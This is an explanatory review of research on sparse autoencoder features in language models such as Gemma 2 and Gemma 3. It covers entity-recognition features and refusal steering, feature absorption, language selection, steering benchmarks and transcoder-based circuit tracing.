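Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used Gemma Scope to study how Gemma 2 handles questions about things it has never encountered. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested the 2B and 9B models on details such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. This sorting is imperfect because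 a model can get details right by chance.

The researchers then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. They scored every feature separately for the four types of name:

score = share of known names on which it fires − share of unknown names on which it fires

A feature that fires on 70% of the known players and 10% of the unknown ones would score 0.6 for players. To find a feature that works for names in general, the researchers chose the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest. They reversed the subtraction to find the best feature for unknown names. They excluded any feature that fired on more than 2% of ordinary tokens.

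In Gemma 2 2B, scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The best "known" feature fires on names such as LeBron James and San Francisco. The best "unknown" feature fires on the invented player Wilson Brown, the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", an altered version of the film title *12 Angry Men*.

As a check, the researchers ran the models on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" feature fired on 53% of the titles and the "known" feature on 6%. This difference is in the expected direction, but the "unknown" feature failed to fire on almost half of the titles. Some titles may have appeared in the training data in another context.

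On ordinary web text, the activations of the two features had correlations of only 0.07 and 0.00 with the probability the model had given the token. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that an "unknown" feature just detects hard-to-predict tokens, such as those in an obscure name.

### Making the model refuse or invent

Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as it answered 100 questions about unknown names. They added a feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. Adding the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost 100% of the questions for every type of name. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown without steering,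 but invented an answer when the "known" feature was added.

The steering was strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the residual stream itself, which may have pushed activations well outside their normal range. The results can be erratic. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin, although it had failed the test of its knowledge about him. At strengths of 200 to 400, it replied that it had no such information. At 500, still within the range the researchers used, it called him a professional soccer player, although every player in the dataset played basketball. At 700 and above, many of its replies began with stray characters.

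A second experiment gives better evidence that the model depends on the "unknown" direction at ordinary strengths. The researchers altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along that direction. They added nothing to the activations, and refusals fell sharply.

Part of the mechanism involves attention heads. As in other models, some heads in the later layers attend to a name and copy facts about it to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these heads promotes "NBA" and "Clippers". Such heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even for known names, and adding the "known" direction increased it. The "unknown" feature therefore seems to make facts harder to retrieve as well as making a refusal more likely.

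Results were weaker in larger models. In Gemma 2 9B, the "unknown" feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, though the second-best candidate did so in nine. Steering affected refusals less in the 9B model and Llama 3.1 8B than in the 2B model, and in Llama the "known" feature didn't reduce them at all.

### From the base model to the chat model

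The dictionaries in these experiments came from the base version of Gemma 2, which has only learned to continue text. Google trained the chat version from this base, using some examples that encourage the model to refuse rather than invent facts. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that this later training connected an existing signal for unfamiliar names to a new behaviour, refusing to answer.

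Lieberum and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on a base model often work on its chat version. They replaced the 9B chat model's activations with dictionary reconstructions as it processed 1,024 of its own replies. The base model's dictionaries harmed predictions only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat model itself. But the base model's dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, which could mean that chat training adds some new features with little influence on the next token.

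Recognising a name doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so Ferrando and colleagues also searched the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, for features that predict mistakes when it does answer. The best feature had an AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. In ordinary text it fires on statements that something is undisclosed or undecided, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

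### Why a feature for "starts with S" misses "short"

An "unknown" feature that does not activate on 47% of new songs would detect hallucinations poorly. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified one reason why features miss cases that their labels cover. They tested the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on naming the first letter of a word, a task they chose because the right answer is never in doubt.

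In a dictionary for layer 3, feature 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. A reader who looked at the texts that activate it would probably accept that label. But it does not fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe on the same activations detects the S. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

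The direction of feature 1085 points slightly towards "starts with S". Its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But on "short" it activates about five times as strongly as feature 6510 usually does, so it adds about as much of the S direction as feature 6510 would have. To test whether the model uses this component, the researchers ablated feature 1085 and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average of the other letters. The drop was much larger than for any other feature. It disappeared when they removed the S component from feature 1085 before ablating the rest.

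Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. The sparsity penalty causes it, just as it favours a combined feature for "the" in physics. An ideal dictionary would rebuild the activation for "short" with two active features, one for the S and one for the word. A dictionary can also tilt the "short" feature so that it points along the sum of the two directions, and leave the S feature off. The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty is lower. If the directions are at right angles and each feature has a strength of 1, the penalties are:

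| | Penalty on total strength | Penalty on number of active features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two separate features | 2λ | 2λ |
| Tilted "short" feature alone | 1.41λ | λ |

The tilt never causes an error, because "short" always starts with S. It also needs no extra entry in the dictionary, so a limit on dictionary size does not prevent it.

A small experiment confirmed the explanation. The researchers trained an autoencoder with four entries on artificial data made from four features. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four perfectly. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the first entry stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second entry's direction became the sum of the two features' directions.

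To measure absorption in real dictionaries, they counted words on which the probe found the right letter, the dictionary's features for that letter were all inactive, and one other feature had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including TopK dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B and standard ones for Qwen2 0.5B. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out words on which several features share the absorption or the letter's main feature fires weakly. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

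Absorption is often harder to spot than feature splitting. In one example of splitting, a dictionary has separate features for words that start with a capital L and a lowercase l, and anyone who finds both can use them together. With absorption, the main feature fails to activate on particular words, and nothing about it indicates which ones. The Arabic feature in Anthropic's one-layer model, which missed the prefix "al-", may be an earlier example of absorption.

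A feature's failure to fire is therefore weak evidence that the property is absent. Labels are usually checked against text on which the feature fires, which can't reveal the cases it misses. Finding those cases requires a separate set of labelled examples that the feature should detect. The same labels can be used to train a linear probe, and in the spelling test no Gemma Scope feature detected first letters as well as a probe did. Choosing a different sparsity only trades one kind of error for another. Features in the sparser dictionaries had few false alarms but many misses, and the reverse was true in the less sparse ones.

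Ablation has the same weakness, because switching off the "starts with S" feature would leave the model's information about the first letter of "short" intact. Chanin and colleagues hope that a second autoencoder, trained on the directions of the first, could separate what absorption has merged. In earlier work, such an autoencoder split an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

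### When Gemma 3 settles on a language

A multilingual model has to determine both what to say and which language to say it in. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tried to find where in the network each becomes fixed. They mainly studied the 34-layer base version of Gemma 3 4B, and used translation because it changes the language but keeps the content the same.

They looked for passages that the model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then ran the bad direction and replaced the residual stream at the prompt's last token with the one from the good direction. This token comes after the name of the target language, just before the translation begins. They did this at 18 of the model's layers, one at a time.

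A replacement that changes the output could have supplied the content of the passage or only an instruction to write English. To separate the two, the researchers compared four versions:

1. the residual stream from the same passage in the good direction;
2. the one from a different passage in the good direction;
3. the average over all passages in the good direction;
4. the bad direction's own residual stream, plus the average difference between the two directions.

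Only the first contains the content of the passage being translated.

Before layer 15, none of them had much effect. Between layers 15 and 16, all four began to switch the output to English. At layer 16, the output's similarity to the correct English translation, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 28.5 points higher than in the unaltered run, with either the right passage or a wrong one. Between 68% and 94% of outputs were in English, depending on the pair of directions. At this depth, the last token therefore supplies the language and nothing specific to the passage.

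Content followed one layer later. When both translation directions had the same target language, a replacement at layer 17 improved the translation if it came from the right passage and made it worse if it came from a wrong one. The result was clearer on a reading test with four possible answers, using questions that the model answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. Replacing the failed run's residual stream with the one from the successful run gave 22% correct answers at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With the residual stream from a different question, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

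Switches to most languages other than English were less common and began only around layers 22 to 24. The best rate was 44% from Khmer to Chinese, 12% between Swedish and Nynorsk Norwegian, and 8% between Russian and Ukrainian. The evidence for the late stage therefore comes from a minority of cases, at least where the languages are close.

The order was the same in two other models:

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Choice between close languages |
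| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama, the switch to English built up over several layers, so its first two stages are less distinct.

Qian and Scherrer interpret the first stage as a default in which the model prepares to write English before it settles on the language requested in the prompt. The replacement test alone doesn't show this, because the English signal came from runs with prompts requesting English. Their interpretation also draws on earlier work that found the middle layers of such models tend to favour English words even when the prompt is in another language.

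### A direction that the dictionary lacks

The fourth version of the replacement adds one fixed direction to the residual stream, and that was enough to switch the output to English. A feature dictionary should contain a direction like this, so Qian and Scherrer searched for it in the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of 262,000 features. Together, the 50 most relevant features could reproduce 80% of the direction at layer 13, but only 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, where the switch happens, and 76% at layer 17. Using 100 features at layer 15 raised the share only to 54%.

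They then tried to switch the output language to English by changing features. They ablated features associated with the original language, added features associated with English, or did both, using three to seven features per layer whose labels they had checked by hand. With these changes, 0% to 5% of outputs were in English, the same as without any intervention. Replacing the whole residual stream raised the share to between 76% and 97%. Using up to 100 features, a smaller dictionary or four times the strength did not improve the feature results.

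Reconstruction error can't easily explain the failure, since these dictionaries rebuilt Gemma's activations closely. The dictionaries for Qwen and Llama were much less accurate, which makes the feature results for those models hard to interpret. The Gemma result resembles the one for cities in GPT-2 small, where the dictionaries also performed worse than directions computed from examples. Another dictionary or another way of selecting features might still find a sparse description of the switch.

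Close languages showed the opposite pattern. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features reproduced 91% to 95% of the direction that separates Norwegian from Swedish or Ukrainian from Russian, yet adding them hardly ever changed the output language. Replacing the whole residual stream at the same layer changed it in only 6% to 7% of cases, so the failure probably has more to do with the token position than with the features. The model may choose between close languages at other tokens.

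The features did better with content. The researchers removed the passage-specific features from each replacement and kept those shared by nearly all passages. This improved the English output at layer 16 but made it worse from layer 17 on, by 3.6 points at first and by 18.5 points at layer 28. Removing an equal amount of random features did more damage at every layer, so the result depends on which features they removed, not just how much.

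### Features that respond to stories

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for features related to how much a text reads like a story, a much looser property than the words, names and languages discussed so far. They studied GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with public dictionaries, including Gemma Scope. Each text's score, from 1 to 5, is the average of three ratings: how prominent its characters are, how clearly it orders events and how vividly it creates a world.

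They selected every feature whose activation correlated at 0.5 or higher with the score across about 13,500 short texts rated by a language model. In Gemma, 2,529 features qualified, or 0.6% of the total. Ablating them on 394 other texts, rated by people, harmed the model's predictions much more for stories than for other writing. The harm correlated with the score at 0.86, compared with 0.07 when the same number of random features were ablated.

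Ablation also changed what the models wrote. In Gemma, it lowered the rating for characters by 1.86 points, compared with 0.36 for random features. For scale, the stories and explanations Gemma wrote without ablation differed by 1.63 points on that rating. When the researchers asked Llama for a story about repairing a bicycle and ablated the features most closely related to characters, it wrote something like a repair manual.

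The comparison with random features is imperfect because the random sets matched the selected ones in number but not in how often their features fire. Many of the selected features may be common ones. According to their automatic labels, some of those with the highest correlations respond to punctuation and the ends of sentences. Disturbing features that fire more often would probably do more damage, but that alone wouldn't explain why the damage was concentrated in stories, or why Gemma's score on a test of elementary science fell less than it did with random features.

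The features also don't divide neatly into the three parts of the definition. Removing the group for characters lowered the rating for events more than removing the group for events did. Three features with nearly identical labels about sentence-ending punctuation fell into three different groups. The causal evidence therefore applies to the whole set, not to any single feature.

The researchers chose the features using English texts, but ablating them also made Gemma worse at picking the right ending for stories in Russian, Chinese and Hindi. In Llama, the effect was significant only in English. They also tested an earlier idea that hallucination is a form of storytelling, in which a model fills a gap in its knowledge with a plausible narrative. Ablating the features made both models slightly better at choosing true statements over common misconceptions. Gemma became worse at preferring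 replies that were faithful to a source, and neither model changed significantly on a third test.

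## Turning features up and down: how reliably the response changes

Demonstrations of steering usually use features that researchers picked because the effect is easy to see, such as the Arabic feature in Anthropic's one-layer model, so they can't show how often a labelled feature changes a response in the way its label predicts. Measuring that requires testing many features, grading the results by a fixed rule and comparing them with a control. Several groups have done this since 2025, mostly on Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

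### Steering against prompting on 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared feature steering with other ways of making a model bring up a concept. They tested four layers, two in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and two in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

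For each concept, the model answered 10 instructions from a public collection while the researchers added the feature's direction to the residual stream. Another language model graded each response 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether the text was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

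If any grade is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent paragraph about baseball that ignores the user's question scores 0. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. The fine-tuning baselines trained Gemma on responses that contained it. A third approach, the difference between average activations, used 72 examples with the concept and 72 without it, and steered along the line from one average to the other. The researchers also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in text, using the AUC (where 0.5 is chance). These are averages over the four layers:

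| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning a few added parameters (LoReFT) | 0.741 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning a few added parameters (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Direction trained both to detect and to steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
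| Feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Fine-tuning all the weights scored 0.676, but the researchers tried it only on the 2B model and 20 concepts. Prompting scored more than five times as high as the labelled features, which scored 0.165. If every response with no zeros had grades of 2, 2 and 1, a score of 0.165 would mean that only 11% of responses had no zeros.

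Unlike the features, the supervised methods had learned from labelled examples, so Wu and colleagues also used those examples to find the feature that best detected each concept. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The contrast was greater for the linear probe, which was among the best detectors but one of the worst tools for steering. So a direction that detects a concept well does not always make the model write about it.

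Part of the low score comes from the labels. Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract themes. The benchmark counts a feature as a failure if it reliably steers towards something its label doesn't mention. Prompting also has an advantage because Google trained the chat models to follow instructions. For judging a feature map, scoring below prompting therefore matters less than scoring below a simple difference between two averages.

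### Why a strong push ruins the text

Wu and colleagues found that, for every method that adds a direction, responses followed the instruction less well as the strength of the addition increased. In the later layers, the grade for including the concept mostly kept rising with strength. In the earlier layers, it rose and then fell, so responses at very high strengths did poorly on both the concept and the instruction.

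One reason is that steering acts at every token, whether or not the concept fits there. Suppose it adds 5 to the logit of "baseball", which would otherwise have a probability of 0.01%. The probability rises to about 1.5%, enough for the word to appear now and then. Doubling the steering strength adds 10 to the logit and raises the probability to about 69%, so the model writes little else. The useful range lies between these two strengths and differs from feature to feature.

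Adding a large vector also weakens the rest of the residual stream, because each layer rescales the stream before using it. In the experiments on unknown names, the added vector was about twice as long as the stream. If the two are at right angles, rescaling shrinks the original content, including the user's question and the sentence so far, to 1/√5, or about 45%, of its usual size.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

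Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offered an explanation for why a feature can detect a concept without steering the response well. According to the summary in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), they distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text a model receives, from output features, which affect the model's writing in ways people can understand. Choosing a feature by the text that activates it may well yield an input feature. Arad and colleagues therefore proposed an output score, which estimates how well a feature will steer, so that researchers can discard weak features beforehand.

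Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, included this score in a direct reply to AxBench, using two layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". Their procedure had three steps:

1. For each post, measure the share of tokens on which a feature fires, and predict a tag if the share exceeds a threshold.
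2. Score every pairing of feature and tag with a version of F1 adjusted for how common the tag is, leaving out tags with too few posts (the researchers settled on a minimum of 50).
3. Drop features with an output score below 0.001 and keep the 50 best remaining pairs.

They then steered with each feature and graded the responses as Wu and colleagues had done. For the two layers of Gemma 2 9B, Wu and colleagues had reported scores of 0.58 and 0.60 for LoRA, but only 0.14 and 0.19 for labelled features. On several forums, the features Jørgensen and Hansen used came close to the LoRA scores. Prompting was still better overall, but the gap had mostly closed on the grade for including the concept. Most of the remaining gap must therefore have come from damage to fluency or instruction following, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage".

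Removing the output-score filter made the results only modestly worse, so most of the improvement came from matching features with better labels. Even without the output score, the features the procedure selected steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. This suggests that choosing features by the text that activates them works better than the distinction between input and output features would imply, at least for broad topics that run through a whole post.

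The comparison with LoRA somewhat favors the features. The LoRA scores come from Wu and colleagues' concepts, which are probably harder to write about than the simple Stack Exchange tags, since prompting also scored higher on the tags. Wu and colleagues describe choosing a steering strength separately for each concept, so the difference can't be explained by Jørgensen and Hansen's suggestion that they used a single strength for all features.

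### Reading a feature's effect from the weights

Researchers can also look for output features without running the model on any text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) did this for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the unembedding to get the tokens it promotes, and its encoder direction by the embeddings to get the tokens that should activate it. They counted a feature as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens were similar in spelling and embedding, and the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature, in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen".

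About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models promote a coherent group of tokens. The exact share depends on thresholds the researchers chose, but the pattern across layers remained when they changed the thresholds. In Gemma, these features are common in the first and last layers and rarer in the middle. In Llama, almost no early features promote a coherent group of tokens, while more than half do in the last layer. Many of Llama's early features respond to particular input tokens instead.

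To check these predictions, Liu and Deng ablated 100 semantic features per layer in the two larger models. For each feature, they used the prompt that activated it most strongly and measured the change in the logit of the token it was predicted to promote most. They compared it with a control feature from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a direction of similar length, but didn't promote a coherent group of tokens. Ablating the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. A change of 0.8 alters a token's odds by a factor of about 2.2.

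The remaining features may still matter even if they have little direct effect on any particular token. An attention head compares a query at one position with a key at each earlier position, and gives more weight to positions whose keys match. Liu and Deng multiplied the decoder directions by the next layer's query and key matrices to find features that should strongly influence where a head attends. They again ablated these features on the prompts that activated them most strongly and compared the results with matched controls. The typical effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times the control's for features that shape queries, and 9 to 37 times for features that shape keys.

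A label based on words would miss a feature's role in directing attention. In Gemma, semantic features tended to influence attention less than other features did, so a map of only the features with clear word meanings would leave out many that direct attention. However, the test favours large effects because each feature was at its most active.

### Features tied to a single word

A feature for a single word should be the simplest case, because its label is hard to get wrong and its predicted effect is specific. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such features in six models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 9B. The full experiment covered 208 layers in five of these models, and two of those five had two types of dictionary.

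They selected features whose decoder direction closely matched one token's embedding, subtracted each feature wherever it was active in a sample of web text, and measured the change in that token's logit. As a control, they ablated other features from the same dictionary with a similar average activation. In 178 of the 208 layers, removing the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more:

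| Model | Dictionary | Layers with a significant effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 |

Some of this is expected given the selection method. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors for its embedding and unembedding, so subtracting a direction that matches a token's embedding tends to lower that token's logit directly. Cho and colleagues repeated the comparison with controls that matched token embeddings equally well, and the difference remained significant in eight of the nine layers they checked.

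Most of the effects are small. In Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, ablating a feature changed the logit by an average of −0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.26 in the last quarter. A change of −0.26 lowers a token's odds by about 23%. This is far less than the effects Liu and Deng found, partly because Cho and colleagues averaged over every position where a feature was active. Across all six models, ablation changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of the features for numbers but only 13% of those for ordinary nouns, the largest group. Also, when a feature is active on the word itself, the measured logit is for the same word coming next, and a word rarely follows itself in text.

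Ablating features in early layers hardly changed the final logit, but it disturbed the layers between the ablation and the output 4 to 16 times as much as ablating features in late layers did. An early feature for a word therefore seems to supply information that later layers use for purposes other than predicting that word again.

The effect of removing a feature also depended on the type of dictionary. Cho and colleagues removed each word's feature and checked whether the word still ranked about as high in a readout of the same layer. It did for 96% to 98% of the Llama Scope features, which suggests that other features carry the same information, but for only 62% to 71% of the Gemma Scope features in Gemma 2. Those figures come from different language models, but the dictionary also mattered within Gemma, where BatchTopK features had larger effects on later layers than Gemma Scope features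 for the same 627 words. In a smaller comparison that changed only the activation function, JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses, had the advantage, so some other part of the training must be responsible. Cho and colleagues conclude that researchers should repeat their ablations whenever they switch dictionaries.

### Features for concepts and features for functions

A feature that helps a model copy a word from the prompt doesn't promote any single word, because the right output depends on the prompt. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Hoang and colleagues compared such function features with features for facts about cities. They used three dictionaries of about 65,000 features each: standard ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK.

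The researchers looked for function features using four tasks in which the prompt sets out the rule. The model had to continue a sequence of random words that had appeared earlier, give the label that the prompt attached to a pair of words, apply a rule about made-up categories ("Every storpist is a stopin"), or translate a word after seeing examples. They kept features that were active at the last token in at least 90% of the prompts the model answered correctly, which left 4 to 78 features per task and dictionary.

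They then ablated all of a task's features together at the last token. Each control set contained the same number of features, with similar activation strength and frequency, so it avoided a weakness of the random controls in the study of story features. Accuracy was 100% beforehand, because the test used only prompts the model had answered correctly. These are the results for the TopK dictionary:

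| Task | Features ablated | Accuracy afterwards (%) | Accuracy with control sets (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 |
| Giving the label for a word pair | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 |
| Applying a made-up rule | 22 | 47.1 | 95.7 |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 |

Changing the selected features hurt performance more than changing the controls in all three dictionaries, though the damage was much smaller in the ReLU dictionary, where accuracy on repeated sequences fell only to 95.7%. The tasks depend on these features as a group, but some of the features may serve a more general purpose, such as preparing a short answer in the format of the examples, rather than copying or translating.

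For the concept features, Hoang and colleagues used a procedure like the one for cities in GPT-2 small. It selected 2,828 to 12,900 features per dictionary that help to change a city's country. They then ablated single features of both kinds in up to 64 prompts each and asked whether the logits changed in the same way every time. One of their measures is

C = average of vᵢ · vₖ over all pairs of different prompts i and k

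where vᵢ lists the changes in all the logits for prompt i, scaled to a length of one. C is 1 if ablation always changes the logits in the same proportions, and near 0 if the changes in different prompts are unrelated.

Only 25 of the 10,632 concept features with enough data had one consistent direction of effect. For about 19% of the concept features, the effects varied but stayed within a small number of directions. Of the 239 function features, 3 had a single direction. Copying would be expected to produce this result, because the same feature might help make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another. A fixed steering vector is unsuited to such a feature, even if the feature is essential to the task.

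The result for concepts is harder to interpret. The measure gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary, including thousands that the model would never write in that context. Small, irregular effects on those tokens can hide agreement on the important ones, as happened when Bricken and colleagues compared two models. A feature for France could therefore reliably promote "France" and still fail this test.

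### Predicting a wrong answer and causing one

In GPT-2 small, the feature that best predicted failures on the Mary-and-John task did not cause them. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale whether features that predict errors also cause them in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*. They gave the chat versions of Gemma 3 1B and 4B eight sets of multiple-choice questions, on subjects including science, medicine and common sense, and recorded the features in Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. Simple classifiers using the activations at the last token distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.715.

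A feature can predict errors for uninteresting reasons, for example because it responds to the letter A and the model chooses A too often. The researchers therefore varied the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers, and gave each feature a risk score for how strongly it depended on these details or on the topic. Of about 81,000 candidates, 2,205 passed this and other checks. From these, they selected the 55 that looked most likely to influence the choice of answer.

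For the causal test, they used

margin = logit of the correct letter − highest logit of a wrong letter

which is positive when the model answers correctly. They changed one feature at a time at every token of the question, at every token of the answer options or at the last token. Each feature was set to zero, set to its average or raised by one, two or four standard deviations, on up to ten new prompts where it was most active. The controls were randomly chosen features that were also active on new prompts.

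| Tokens changed | Features | Interventions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question or options | Selected | 41,280 | 35 | 36 |
| Question or options | Random | 28,545 | 8 | 13 |
| Last token | Selected | 2,500 | 2 | 9 |
| Last token | Random | 9,950 | 18 | 22 |

Adjusting the selected features in the question and the options moved the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random features, and corrected a larger share of wrong answers. But it also turned about as many right answers into wrong ones, and both outcomes were very rare. The direction of the effect often changed when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options. The size of the change grew steadily with the strength of the adjustment in only about half of the cases. At the last token, adjusting the selected features moved the margin less than adjusting random ones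 did.

The researchers also adapted HalluSAE, a method that uses features to detect invented facts. Its features moved the margin at the last token by 1.76 on average, about 11 times as far as the selected features did. But in 3,650 interventions, they corrected only five wrong answers and made nine correct ones wrong. They were typically active on 58% of the prompts, compared with about 0.1% for the selected features, and 95.5% of those in the HalluSAE classifier had failed the check for dependence on format and topic. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the features they found reflect how the possible answers compete in a particular prompt, rather than a general mechanism that produces wrong answers.

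## Tracing one answer from prompt to output

To explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, researchers need to know which features activated which others. MLP layers make this difficult because a sparse autoencoder's feature usually spreads across many neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. Tracing how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it can therefore involve thousands of neurons.

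Marks and colleagues avoided this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* by estimating effects from gradients, but a gradient through an MLP layer changes from prompt to prompt. If an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, researchers still don't know whether Polish surnames always activate that later feature, or whether English surnames would too.

### Replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder

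Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, dealt with this by replacing the whole MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider network in which only a few units are active at a time:

z = ReLU(Ex + c)

T(x) = Dz + b

L = average over all x of ( ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ) )

Here x is the input to the MLP layer, z lists the feature activations and T(x) is the predicted output. A transcoder learns to reproduce the MLP layer's output, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct its own input.

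This makes the connections between features simple to calculate. If feature i is in an earlier layer than feature j, its direct contribution to j at the same token is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is feature i's decoder direction and eⱼ is feature j's row in the encoder. If the dot product is 0.4 and feature i has an activation of 5, it adds 2 to feature j's input. Only the activation depends on the prompt. The dot product stays the same for every text, so it describes how the two features are connected in general. A similar formula covers contributions that pass through an attention head from one token to another.

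To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues started from one feature, kept the earlier features that contributed most to it, and repeated the process for each of those. They also used token embeddings in place of dᵢ to see which tokens would activate a feature, as Liu and Deng later did. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Polish and similar surnames.

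Transcoder features seem about as readable as autoencoder features. The researchers examined 50 of each from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder harmed predictions no more than using an autoencoder with a similar number of active features.

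### Anthropic's method, step by step

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended this approach from single layers to a whole model in *Circuit Tracing*. They developed the extended method on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Anthropic hasn't disclosed Haiku's size, so results from it may not apply to small models as this reference defines them.

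The method begins with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers up to that point:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where a(k) lists the activations of the features in layer k, and D(k→ℓ) holds the directions they write to layer ℓ. This shortens the chains that researchers have to follow. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders for single layers gave a path of seven steps that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them all to features in the first layer.

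The next step is to replace all the MLP layers with the transcoder. In the 18-layer model, this replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases. But a replacement that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

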